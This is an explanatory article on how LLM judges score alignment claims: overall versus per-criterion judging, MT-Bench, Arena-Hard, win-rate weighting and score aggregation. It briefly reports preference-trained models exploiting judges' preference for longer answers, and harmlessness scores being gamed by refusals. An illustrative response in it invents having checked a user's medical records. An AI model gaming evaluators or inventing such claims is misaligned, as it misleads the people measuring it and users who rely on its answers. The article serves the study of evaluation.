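# Overall versus criterion-by-criterion LLM judging of multi-dimensional alignment claims

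## What does it mean to claim that a model is better aligned on several dimensions?

Alignment is the effort to make a language model behave as its developers and users want. Researchers usually split this goal into several qualities, most commonly helpfulness (the response does what the user asked), harmlessness (it does not cause or assist damage) and honesty (the model claims only what it has grounds for and admits when it is unsure). Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many papers measure these qualities with an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the responses and rates or compares them. A judge can give one overall verdict on a response or a separate score for each quality.

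Suppose a team fine-tunes two copies of the same base model, meaning that it trains each copy further on a smaller, specialised dataset. One copy learns from overall preference labels, and the other from separate ratings for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The team then reports that the second copy is better aligned. To check this claim, a reader has to know what data each copy learned from and what "better" means across the three qualities.

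### The two training signals

To produce an overall preference label, an annotator (a person, or often another language model) reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The training record holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, and nothing else. This is a scalar preference signal. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set out the usual assumption behind such data, the Bradley–Terry model: every response has a single hidden score $r$, and the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

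$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance. The annotator may well have had particular qualities in mind, but the label doesn't record them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort the reasons that human annotators wrote for their preferences, and 90.1% of those reasons mentioned factors close to the dataset's rated attributes, such as correctness and clarity. If one annotator cares mostly about safety and the next about detail, their labels mix two weightings, which is one reason *SPO* (2024) gives for training on each dimension separately.

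To produce a multi-dimensional preference signal, annotators judge each quality separately. For *HelpSteer* (2023), human annotators rated every response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The BeaverTails dataset, which Zhou and colleagues used, has separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separate judgments matter when the qualities conflict. If response A is more helpful and response B is more harmless, any single score has to rank one above the other. Reducing the two comparisons to one discards the information about the trade-off, as *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) points out.

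Ratings collected separately may still be combined for training. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, then averaged the four ratings into one number to train their reward model (a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer). They also trained a version on GPT-4's overall scores. Across four sets of human preferences, the model trained on averaged ratings predicted the human choice 71.0% of the time and the one trained on overall scores 69.9%, and most of the gap came from one dataset. Even this small advantage is hard to attribute to rating the aspects separately, because GPT-4 also scored four responses side by side when it rated the aspects, but only one at a time when it gave overall scores. Cui and colleagues name both the separate aspects and the side-by-side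 scoring as possible causes.

According to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), using a single number keeps training simple but loses nuance between dimensions, while using several objectives preserves that nuance but makes training slower and less stable.

### Four claims that sound alike

The team in the example might mean that its ratings-trained copy is better overall, on one named dimension or on every dimension, or that it strikes a better trade-off between them. Real results can support one of these claims while contradicting another. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared many training methods from the same starting models. Four rows from one of their experiments, which used Llama-3 as the base model and HelpSteer2 as a source of training data, show this.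 DPO is a standard method for training on preference pairs, MODPO is the multi-objective version by Zhou and colleagues, and MORA, Huang and colleagues' own method, rewrites prompts so that each one calls for several qualities at once.

| Model | Harmless (%) | Helpful (%) | Truthful (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| DPO baseline | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
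| MODPO | 71.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 67.5 |
| MORA | 99.9 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 81.1 |

(The match with the imagined team is loose, since the DPO baseline also learned from data sorted by dimension.)

MODPO beats the DPO baseline by 3.7 points on average, but this makes it better overall only if one accepts the average's equal weights. MODPO gains 19 points on harmlessness and loses about 4 on each of the other two dimensions, so it stays ahead as long as harmlessness counts for more than roughly 17% of the total, with the rest split evenly. A developer of a tool for fiction editors might reasonably give harmlessness less weight than that. The scores also come from three different instruments: the share of responses to harmful requests that passed a safety classifier, a win rate from an LLM judge, and a multiple-choice score. A point on one is not obviously worth a point on another. A claim that a model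 is "better overall" therefore needs either stated weights or an overall verdict from a judge, whose weighting is hidden.

A claim that a model is better aligned on one dimension needs a measure that other dimensions don't affect. To measure helpfulness, Huang and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore whether an answer is harmful and score only how well it addresses the question. A claim of better helpfulness can be true even if the model gets worse on other dimensions. When they trained the Llama-3 model on helpfulness alone, its helpfulness win rate rose from 50.0% to 68.3%, but its harmless rate fell from 46.7% to 30.0%. The average of the two barely changed, from 48.4 to 49.2.

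Papers that report an improvement on one dimension often also claim that another did not get worse. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), for example, reports better helpfulness "while maintaining comparable harmlessness". The claim of comparable harmlessness needs its own evidence, and the lack of a significant difference is not enough, because a small test can miss large differences. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a stricter standard, although it compares the accuracy of judges, not training methods. It reports parity only when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within five points of zero, and calls a result inconclusive if it shows neither parity nor a significant difference.

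"Better on every dimension" is the most demanding of the four claims, since one reversal refutes it. It requires a separate comparison on each dimension, with each difference larger than noise. In the table, MORA beats the DPO baseline on harmlessness and truthfulness but trails it on helpfulness by 0.4 points, a gap that could be chance because the table gives no margins of error. In the parallel experiment with UltraFeedback data, MORA leads on all three. An average cannot replace these comparisons, because it can rise while some scores fall. MODPO's average went up although two of its three scores went down. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (2025) describes significant gains in average performance as "indicating balanced improvements across all three alignment dimensions", which does not follow.

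One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Neither MODPO nor the DPO baseline dominates the other in the table, and two points are not enough to tell whether MODPO reached a better trade-off or only a more cautious one that DPO could have reached with more safety data. To find out, a researcher has to train a family of models with each method at different weightings and compare the Pareto fronts, which are the models in each family that no other member dominates. Zhou and colleagues did this for MODPO, with six weightings from pure harmlessness to pure helpfulness. In a controlled test where two reward models supplied the "true" scores, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective reinforcement learning, generally ahead on helpfulness and slightly behind on harmlessness. They suspect that harmlessness is easy for reinforcement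 learning because a model can achieve it by refusing to answer. When they trained on real human feedback, they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evaluators, and they list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

### Four ways to ask a judge

Most of these claims therefore depend on what a judge was asked. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. Response A reads: "No, together they can cause serious bleeding. I checked your medical records, and paracetamol is fine for you." Response B reads: "I can't advise on medicines. Please ask a pharmacist." Response A gives the warning the user needs, but the model had no records to check. The table shows the four main judging formats, with invented answers.

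| Format | The judge sees | The judge has to answer | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pairwise comparison | A and B | Which response is better? | A |
| Overall direct rating | A | How good is this response, from 1 to 5? | 3 |
| All criteria in a joint call | A | Rate helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, each from 1 to 5. | 5, 3, 1 |
| One criterion per separate call | A, in three requests | How helpful is it? How harmless? How honest? (one question per request) | 5; 3; 1 |

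Only the per-criterion answers give any sign of the false claim about the records, but they don't settle whether A is the better response. Joint and separate calls may also produce different sets of three scores. In the joint call, the judge may have already written down a 5 for helpfulness before it scores honesty, and that could affect the honesty score.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran all four formats on the same benchmark, with yes-or-no criteria instead of a five-point scale. Other papers use many variants of these formats, and the qualities listed in a prompt are a poor guide to which format a paper used. For example, a prompt in *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) describes honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness at length but then asks for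 one overall decision between two responses. This is overall scoring, as in the benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has a prompt for separate calls, which gives the rubric for a single aspect and allows only an integer from 1 to 5 as the answer. Huang and colleagues' helpfulness prompt is a hybrid in which the judge sees two responses side by side and scores both on one criterion.

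The word "holistic" is particularly confusing because researchers use it for different things. Pombal and colleagues use it in the common sense, for a single score or ranking of the whole response. Rao and Callison-Burch use "whole-rubric (holistic)" for a joint call, in which the judge reads all the criteria at once but returns a separate verdict for each. Their "holistic" results are therefore not evidence about overall scoring. Readers can tell the two methods apart by checking whether the judge returns one verdict per response or one per criterion.

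### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on rankings

Researchers usually check a judge against human ratings, which they can do at two levels. At the verdict level, they check whether the judge and the humans agree on single responses or comparisons. At the system level, they check whether both rank the competing models or training methods in the same order once all the verdicts are added up. Most of these checks use one or more of three statistics.

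Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If humans give four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the two never gave the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore adds a second test, based on Cohen's kappa, to check agreement. Of 54 judges, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed the second test.

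Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same verdict, beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share to expect by chance. If a judge and a human each pick A half the time and agree on 70 of 100 comparisons, chance accounts for 50, and kappa is 0.4. If both pick A 90 times in 100, they would agree on 82 by luck alone, so an agreement rate of 82% then means a kappa of zero.

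Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It counts the pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite order, and divides by the number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, so if the judge swaps two neighbours and gets everything else right, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

A judge can do badly on individual verdicts and still rank systems well. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 with the human votes, yet its ranking of the nine systems reached a tau of 0.89, meaning that two of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order. This is partly because scattered errors cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, and partly because each human verdict was a single user's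 vote, which is itself noisy. *ProactBench* (2026) reports a similar gap in agreement between judges, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.46 on single labels and rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.89 on the order of the models.

Errors cancel out only if they do not favour one system. GPT-6 Luna, another of Han and Kim's judges, had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17. If its preferences simply differed from those of the voters, more verdicts from it would not have helped much. In search evaluation, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that LLM judges clearly favoured LLM-based ranking systems.

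The claim about the two fine-tuned copies is a system-level claim about a single pair. A tau of 0.89 across nine systems still allows two reversed pairs, and it is impossible to tell from tau alone which two. Pairs close in quality are the most likely candidates. Han and Kim cite work by Brocai and Becker on text ranking in which disagreement was concentrated where the quality gap was small. Two copies of one base model, trained on different labels, may well be such a pair.

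## How do MT-Bench and Arena-Hard reduce many judgments to one number?

MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are widely used benchmarks built on overall scoring. In both, researchers ask a model a fixed set of questions, have a judge give a single verdict on each answer, and combine the verdicts into one number. The rule for combining them can decide which model wins, since the same ten verdicts can produce a win rate of 60% or 33%.

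### MT-Bench

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench to measure how well chatbots hold a conversation and follow instructions. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, STEM, and the humanities and social sciences. In one writing question, the model must first write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

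The judge, originally GPT-4, sees one model's answer at a time. Its prompt lists six qualities to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation and then gives one rating from 1 to 10. The MT-Bench score is the average of the model's 160 ratings, one for each turn.

Maths questions needed a different prompt because GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers. In a small test of ten maths questions, each judged in both answer orders, it did so in 14 of 20 cases. When Zheng and colleagues added a reference solution to the prompt, that number fell to 3. The reference prompt lists only correctness and helpfulness, so the final average mixes ratings given under two different lists of qualities.

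MT-Bench also has a pairwise variant, in which the judge reads two models' answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. They counted a win only if the same answer won both times and otherwise recorded a tie.

The MT-Bench paper validated its judge, GPT-4, against the judgments of 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared answers from six models. On first-turn answers, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for random guessing. These figures are out of date because they describe a 2023 judge and 2023 models. But agreement fell from close to 100% for models far apart in quality to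 only about 70% for the closest pairs, and that pattern still matters when comparing similar models, such as two fine-tuned copies of one base model.

### Arena-Hard

MT-Bench has trouble telling good models apart. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) counted the pairs among 20 leading models whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, while their own benchmark, Arena-Hard, separated 87.4%.

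Arena-Hard has 500 single-turn prompts, which Li and colleagues selected from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and technical accuracy, and only prompts with at least six of them stayed in the pool. (These qualities describe the prompts. The judge does not score responses on them.)

Every model answers all 500 prompts, and the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model (GPT-4-0314 in the first version). The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt and looks for mistakes in the two responses. It then considers whether they are helpful, relevant, concise and, where the task needs it, creative, and whether they leave out anything important. Finally, it picks one of five labels: A significantly better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, or B significantly better.

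Arena-Hard's judge repeats each comparison with the order of the responses swapped, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model. Both verdicts go into the total even if they contradict each other, unlike in MT-Bench's pairwise variant.

The labels do not count equally. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, gives the rule: a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one, and a tie as half a win. If $S$ stands for the number of strong verdicts, $s$ for slight ones and $T$ for ties, the weighted share of wins is

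$$W = \frac{3S_{\text{win}} + s_{\text{win}} + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{3(S_{\text{win}} + S_{\text{loss}}) + s_{\text{win}} + s_{\text{loss}} + T}$$

Suppose a model collects six slight wins and four strong losses. Three reasonable scoring rules give three different results:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every win counts once | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| The five labels are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points | (6 × 75 + 4 × 0) / 10 | 45% |
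| Strong preferences count three times (Arena-Hard) | 6 / (6 + 4 × 3) | 33% |

The model beats the baseline under the first rule and loses to it under the other two. If a strong preference counts as $k$ wins, the result flips at $k = 1.5$. Li and colleagues chose a scale that penalizes large losses because it separates models well. That statistical reason doesn't show that one bad failure cancels out exactly three small successes for a user. The choice of rule doesn't always matter. Yorke used the evenly spaced scale for her main analysis and reached the same conclusions with Arena-Hard's weights.

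The last step is the Bradley–Terry model. The first section used it for the hidden scores of single responses, but here each model $m$ has one strength, $\beta_m$, and the chance that it beats the baseline $b$ is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_m - \beta_b)}}$$

A program finds the strengths that best fit the weighted verdicts and then, as *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes, converts them back into win rates against the baseline. In the example, the fitted gap $\beta_m - \beta_b$ is −0.69, which converts back to 33%. Fitting doesn't change the win rate here because every comparison involves the same baseline, so each model's strength depends only on its own weighted share of wins. Fitting becomes useful when the formula includes other influences on the verdict, such as length.

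To estimate the uncertainty, Li and colleagues redrew the verdicts at random 100 times and recalculated the scores. For models near 50%, the 95% interval extended about 2.5 points to either side. Scores of 49% and 51% are therefore too close to show which of two copies is better.

### Correcting for length and style

LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, which can distort benchmark scores. AlpacaEval, a third benchmark of this kind, has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

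They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. AlpacaEval 2 reports this estimate as the length-controlled win rate. After the correction, the same model scored between 41.9% and 51.6%. Open models trained on human preferences lost the most places in the ranking, which fits the idea that they had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. A new training method can also gain a few points by making answers longer.

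Arena-Hard's version, style control, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_m - \beta_b + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

Here $z$ holds the differences between the two answers in length and in their use of headers, bold text and lists, and $\gamma$ holds the estimated effect of each difference on the verdict. The differences are relative, so 40 tokens against 20 is a much larger difference than 520 against 500. The reported score uses $z = 0$. Li and colleagues tested the correction by telling Llama-3.1-70B to explain everything in as much detail as possible. This raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5 but slightly lowered its style-controlled score, from 41.7 to 39.8.

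Both corrections treat length as a matter of style, which is not always right. If a medical answer is longer because it contains a necessary warning, the correction may remove credit the answer deserved.

Dubois and colleagues fit the length effect separately for each model, so that old scores stay the same when a new model is added to the leaderboard. Arena-Hard's formula instead uses one $\gamma$ for all models, so a model's style-controlled score depends partly on which other models are in the calculation.

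### What changed in version 2.0

Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 500 new hard prompts, of which Yorke counts 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a third-party summary of the software, also lists 250 creative-writing prompts. Yorke's test on the hard prompts used o3-mini as the baseline, so a score of 50% means parity with that model rather than with GPT-4-0314, the baseline in the first version, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

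The judge changed as well. According to Yorke, the official setup now uses a Gemini 2.5 judge with style control. Teams that use OpenAI's models can choose GPT-4.1 instead, which is also the code's default. Two teams can therefore run "Arena-Hard v2.0" with different judges. The benchmark still uses the swapped order, the five labels and the triple weight for strong preferences.

### The judge sets the trade-off

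The MT-Bench and Arena-Hard prompts both list several qualities, but neither gives them weights. The lists also differ, since MT-Bench's includes depth and level of detail while Arena-Hard's includes concision. Neither prompt specifies whether a creative answer with one factual error beats a dull but correct one.

Given the first section's two answers about ibuprofen and warfarin, a judge using the Arena-Hard prompt should notice both A's false claim about medical records and what B leaves out by only referring the user to a pharmacist. One judge might call A slightly better because its warning could prevent serious bleeding. Another might call B significantly better because a chatbot that invents medical records is dangerous. Both would have followed the prompt, yet the first verdict adds one win for A and the second adds three for B.

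Neither benchmark's judge prompt mentions harmlessness, and honesty appears only as accuracy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study largely neglects safety and that the dimensions of helpfulness are "all combined into a single metric". A method that makes a model safer may leave its score unchanged, or lower it if the model now refuses some requests that the judge would have preferred it to answer.

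Researchers could settle more of these conflicts in the prompt. For one of her experiments, Yorke wrote criteria that put factual and technical accuracy first, even when the other response is more helpful. These criteria don't provide a full set of weights, but they resolve one common conflict in advance. The judge may still not follow them. Feuer and colleagues found that overall verdicts on Arena-Hard often did not follow from the same judge's scores on the criteria, as a later section explains.

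Arena-Hard sets only one trade-off directly, through style control, which removes the estimated effect of length and formatting after the judge has given its verdicts. It has no similar adjustment for how the judge weighs helpfulness against honesty or harmlessness.

### Is one number enough?

Arena-Hard's single score is cheap to produce. Li and colleagues put the cost at $20 per model, and *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the LMSYS post that launched the benchmark, put it at $25. Chatbot Arena needs more than 10,000 human votes per model. A team that trains dozens of variants in a month can test each of them on Arena-Hard. Because the prompts and the baseline stay fixed, the team can compare the results directly if it also keeps the same judge and settings.

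An overall verdict is also close to how people choose. Someone who uses two chatbots and keeps one doesn't score them separately for accuracy and creativity. Chatbot Arena's voters likewise pick the response they prefer. Arena-Hard's ranking of the 20 models had a 93.2% rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's, or 98.6% when Li and colleagues applied style control to both rankings. This is good evidence that Arena-Hard can help a team predict which model users will prefer.

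Correlation with human votes is much weaker evidence for honesty or harmlessness. Voters usually don't know the answers to the questions they ask, and Dubois and colleagues warn that internet users may focus on surface features and overlook things that are hard to check, such as factuality. If voters prefer a confident falsehood, a judge that matches their preferences will favor it too, and the correlation will still be high.

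Readers also can't see trade-offs from the overall score alone. When a method improves harmlessness but worsens other qualities, as MODPO did in the first section, the score could go up or down, depending on the judge.

When Arena-Hard is used to compare two training methods, it compares each fine-tuned copy only with the baseline, so a slightly higher score does not prove that one copy is better than the other. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, both copies beat the baseline on 48, both lose on 48, and only copy A beats it on the last 4. If every win counts once, A scores 52% and B scores 48%. But B's answers might all be slightly better than A's on the 96 prompts where they had the same result, and B would then win a direct comparison by 96 to 4. This case is extreme, and the five labels would capture some of the difference. Comparing the two copies directly would avoid the problem and take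 the same amount of judging per pair of answers.

Feuer and colleagues raise a related objection to the Bradley–Terry step, which gives each model a single strength and so assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. They argue that real preferences often break this rule and that the final ranking looks more certain than the verdicts behind it. Some of that added certainty is harmless, because averaging 1,000 noisy verdicts should produce a more stable result than any one of them. Arena-Hard's data also can't reveal violations of the rule, since the judge compares every model only with the baseline.

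### Which benchmarks do preference-optimization papers use?

Feuer and colleagues describe LLM-judged benchmarks as widely used in research on alignment and reinforcement learning. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. It proposes a training method that combines existing preference data with new responses from the model, and tests it on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. It describes the goal of alignment as making models helpful, honest and harmless, but all three benchmarks use overall scoring and provide little information about honesty or harmlessness. Better results therefore support only the claim that the method is better overall. Huang and colleagues (2026) instead used the three separate instruments described in the first section.

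The name of a benchmark doesn't tell the reader which judge a paper used. The standard settings differ between benchmarks and, for Arena-Hard, between versions:

| | Standard judge | Baseline | Correction | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | None | None | Average rating, 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Length | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard, first version | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | Length and formatting, optional | Weighted win rate |
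| Arena-Hard v2.0 | Gemini 2.5 (official) or GPT-4.1 (default in the code) | o3-mini | Length and formatting, in the official configuration | Weighted win rate |

A paper that reports only "Arena-Hard: 48%" omits the comparison model, the judge and whether long answers had an advantage. The choice of judge matters even when the average barely changes. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with a Gemini model as the judge, many individual verdicts changed, as a later section describes.

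## How does criterion-by-criterion scoring work, and how are the scores combined?

When a judge scores helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty separately, the researchers, rather than the judge, decide whether an invented medical record outweighs a useful warning. They do this by choosing the criteria and how to draw one conclusion from the scores. Readers can inspect these choices, unlike the weighting inside an overall verdict, but the choices can still determine which model is rated higher.

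### One win rate for each dimension

Many papers on multi-objective alignment, which trains a model for several qualities at once, report a separate win rate for each quality. The judge compares two answers on one quality and is told to ignore the others. Zhou and colleagues evaluated MODPO this way in 2023. For helpfulness, the judge had to rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the question and leave any harmfulness out of the score. For harmlessness, it had to disregard helpfulness and check for prejudice, insults, pornography, illegality and breaches of privacy. In both cases the judge gave its scores before explaining them, so the explanation could not improve the scores.

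*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version of this design. The MPO method combines several models, each trained for one quality, into a single model by mixing their output probabilities. For every pair of answers, the judge gets three separate requests, asking which answer is more helpful, which is more harmless and which is funnier. It replies to each with only "Response A", "Response B" or "Tie".

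Zhou and colleagues tested models on questions designed to provoke harmful answers. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's car, working instructions are more helpful by their definition, but a refusal is more harmless. Much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore comes from the choice of questions. A model could improve on both at once when answering questions about cooking or tax forms, so a trade-off measured on hostile questions is weak evidence about everyday use.

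Papers also treat ties differently. Suppose a model wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 20. Wang and colleagues drop the ties, which would give 45 out of 80, or 56%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 55%. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides wins by all comparisons, which gives 45%. Under this rule, a model can score below 50% and still win more often than it loses.

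The papers differ in their judges too:

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | None |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, division not stated | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, division not stated | Humour: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, division not stated |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Safety classifier | LLM judge | Truthfulness: multiple-choice test |

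The two more recent papers still measure each dimension separately, but Huang and colleagues use an LLM judge for only one of their three.

### What two judges do to a trade-off

Zhou and colleagues say they used GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness because evaluating answers to such provocative questions violated GPT-4's content policy. Their two win rates therefore come from judges of different ability, which can distort the apparent trade-off even if neither judge is biased towards a particular method.

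Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict in a share $e$ of comparisons, at random. If a model's true win rate is $p$, the judge will report

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

Any change in the true win rate then shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. Imagine that the harmlessness judge errs in 5% of cases and the helpfulness judge in 25%, and that new training raises harmlessness by 20 points and lowers helpfulness by 20:

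| | True win rate, before and after | Observed win rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 60%, 80% | 59%, 77% |
| Helpfulness | 80%, 60% | 65%, 55% |
| Average | 70%, 70% | 62%, 66% |

A trade with equal gains and losses now appears to gain 18 points and lose only 10. These error rates are invented, but the weaker judge will always make changes on its dimension look smaller.

Comparing two methods on the same dimension is safer than comparing scores across dimensions because, over many comparisons, random errors shrink the gap between the methods without reversing it. Zhou and colleagues' finding that MODPO reached a better front than multi-objective reinforcement learning could therefore hold even with two judges, unless one judge favours one of the methods. But the two judges' scores could not support a claim about how much helpfulness is lost for each point of harmlessness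 gained.

Using the same judge throughout would remove one cause of distortion, but the judge may still be more accurate on some dimensions than others. For example, it may be good at recognising insults but bad at spotting wrong answers to chemistry questions. To compare changes across dimensions, researchers would need to know the judge's error rate on each one, which they could estimate from a sample that people have also rated.

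### Scores, skill scales and checklists

A win rate shows that one answer is better than another, but both may be poor. Researchers can measure absolute quality by having the judge rate one answer at a time.

Yang and colleagues scored answers one criterion at a time in one of their experiments with MetaAligner, a separate model that rewrites another model's answers to improve them on named objectives. GPT-4 read a question, an answer and a one-sentence objective, such as "The response should not tell lies" for honesty, and returned a score from 0 to 10. The prompt describes only the ends of the scale, with 0 as inferior performance and 10 as close to human performance, so the difference between a 6 and a 7 is left to GPT-4. A scale that ends near human quality also leaves little room to tell strong current models apart.

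When MetaAligner rewrote answers to improve only instruction following, GPT-4's scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness also rose. The answers may have improved in all these ways, or a good impression on one criterion may have raised the judge's scores on the others, a problem that a later section examines.

More detailed scales describe every level. For a dataset on mental health, Yang and colleagues had psychology PhD students rate answers from 0 to 3 on qualities including professionalism. An answer got 0 if it gave no supporting evidence or missed a highly critical symptom, such as thoughts of suicide, and 3 if it covered all the relevant evidence in the post. GPT-4 later judged professionalism on the test set using only a one-sentence description: the answer should provide "evidence with high quality and reliability". The students and GPT-4 therefore judged professionalism by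 different standards.

Skill scales extend this approach to a fixed list of abilities. FLASK, which Ye, Kim and colleagues released in 2023, has twelve skills, including factuality, readability and harmlessness. Each question comes with the three skills that matter most for it. The judge reads the answer and rates it from 1 to 5 on each of the three, using the written description of each level. This makes the scores more relevant, because logical correctness matters more in a proof than in a birthday poem. But the judge doesn't score the other nine skills, so a harmful remark in a maths answer may go unrecorded.

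HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses a checklist of yes-or-no criteria that doctors wrote for each conversation. The judge gets one criterion at a time, reads the conversation, and decides whether the last answer meets that criterion. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. An answer's score is its total points divided by the highest total possible.

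An invented checklist for the first section's two answers about ibuprofen and warfarin shows how this works.

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | +8 | Yes | No |
| Tells the user to consult a pharmacist or doctor | +5 | No | Yes |
| Claims to have seen records it could not have seen | −6 | Yes | No |
| Score | out of 13 | 2 (15%) | 5 (38%) |

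Response B wins, but if the penalty for the false claim were 2 points instead of 6, Response A would score 6 points, or 46%, and win. A judge can answer each of these questions more easily than "How good is this answer?", but whoever assigned the points has already decided how serious an invented record is.

### From several scores to one conclusion

Suppose two models have these average scores out of 10:

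| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Model M | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum. If $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1, then

$$\text{total} = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

With equal weights, M wins by 7.2 to 7.0. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for each of the others, S wins by 7.4 to 7.2. S leads by 0.8 on helpfulness and trails by 1.4 on harmlessness, so it wins whenever helpfulness has more than 1.75 times the weight of harmlessness. The models tie on honesty, so its weight doesn't affect their order.

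Other rules produce other winners:

| Rule | Model S | Model M | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7.0 | 7.2 | M |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 7.4 | 7.2 | S |
| Harmlessness must be at least 7 | Fails | Passes | M |
| Helpfulness must be at least 7.5 | Passes | Fails | S |
| Only the worst score counts | 6.0 | 7.0 | M |
| Pareto dominance | Ahead on one criterion | Ahead on one criterion | Neither |

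A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, always at the same rate. This assumption of a fixed rate may not match what people want, and Zhou and colleagues, who also combined their training objectives this way, list it as a limitation. Suppose a third model, L, scores 7.5 on helpfulness, 6.6 on harmlessness and 7.0 on honesty. Under any set of weights, either S or M has a higher total, so a team that picks the model with the highest weighted sum would never choose L. Yet L is the only one of the three that meets a standard of 7.5 for helpfulness and 6.5 for harmlessness.

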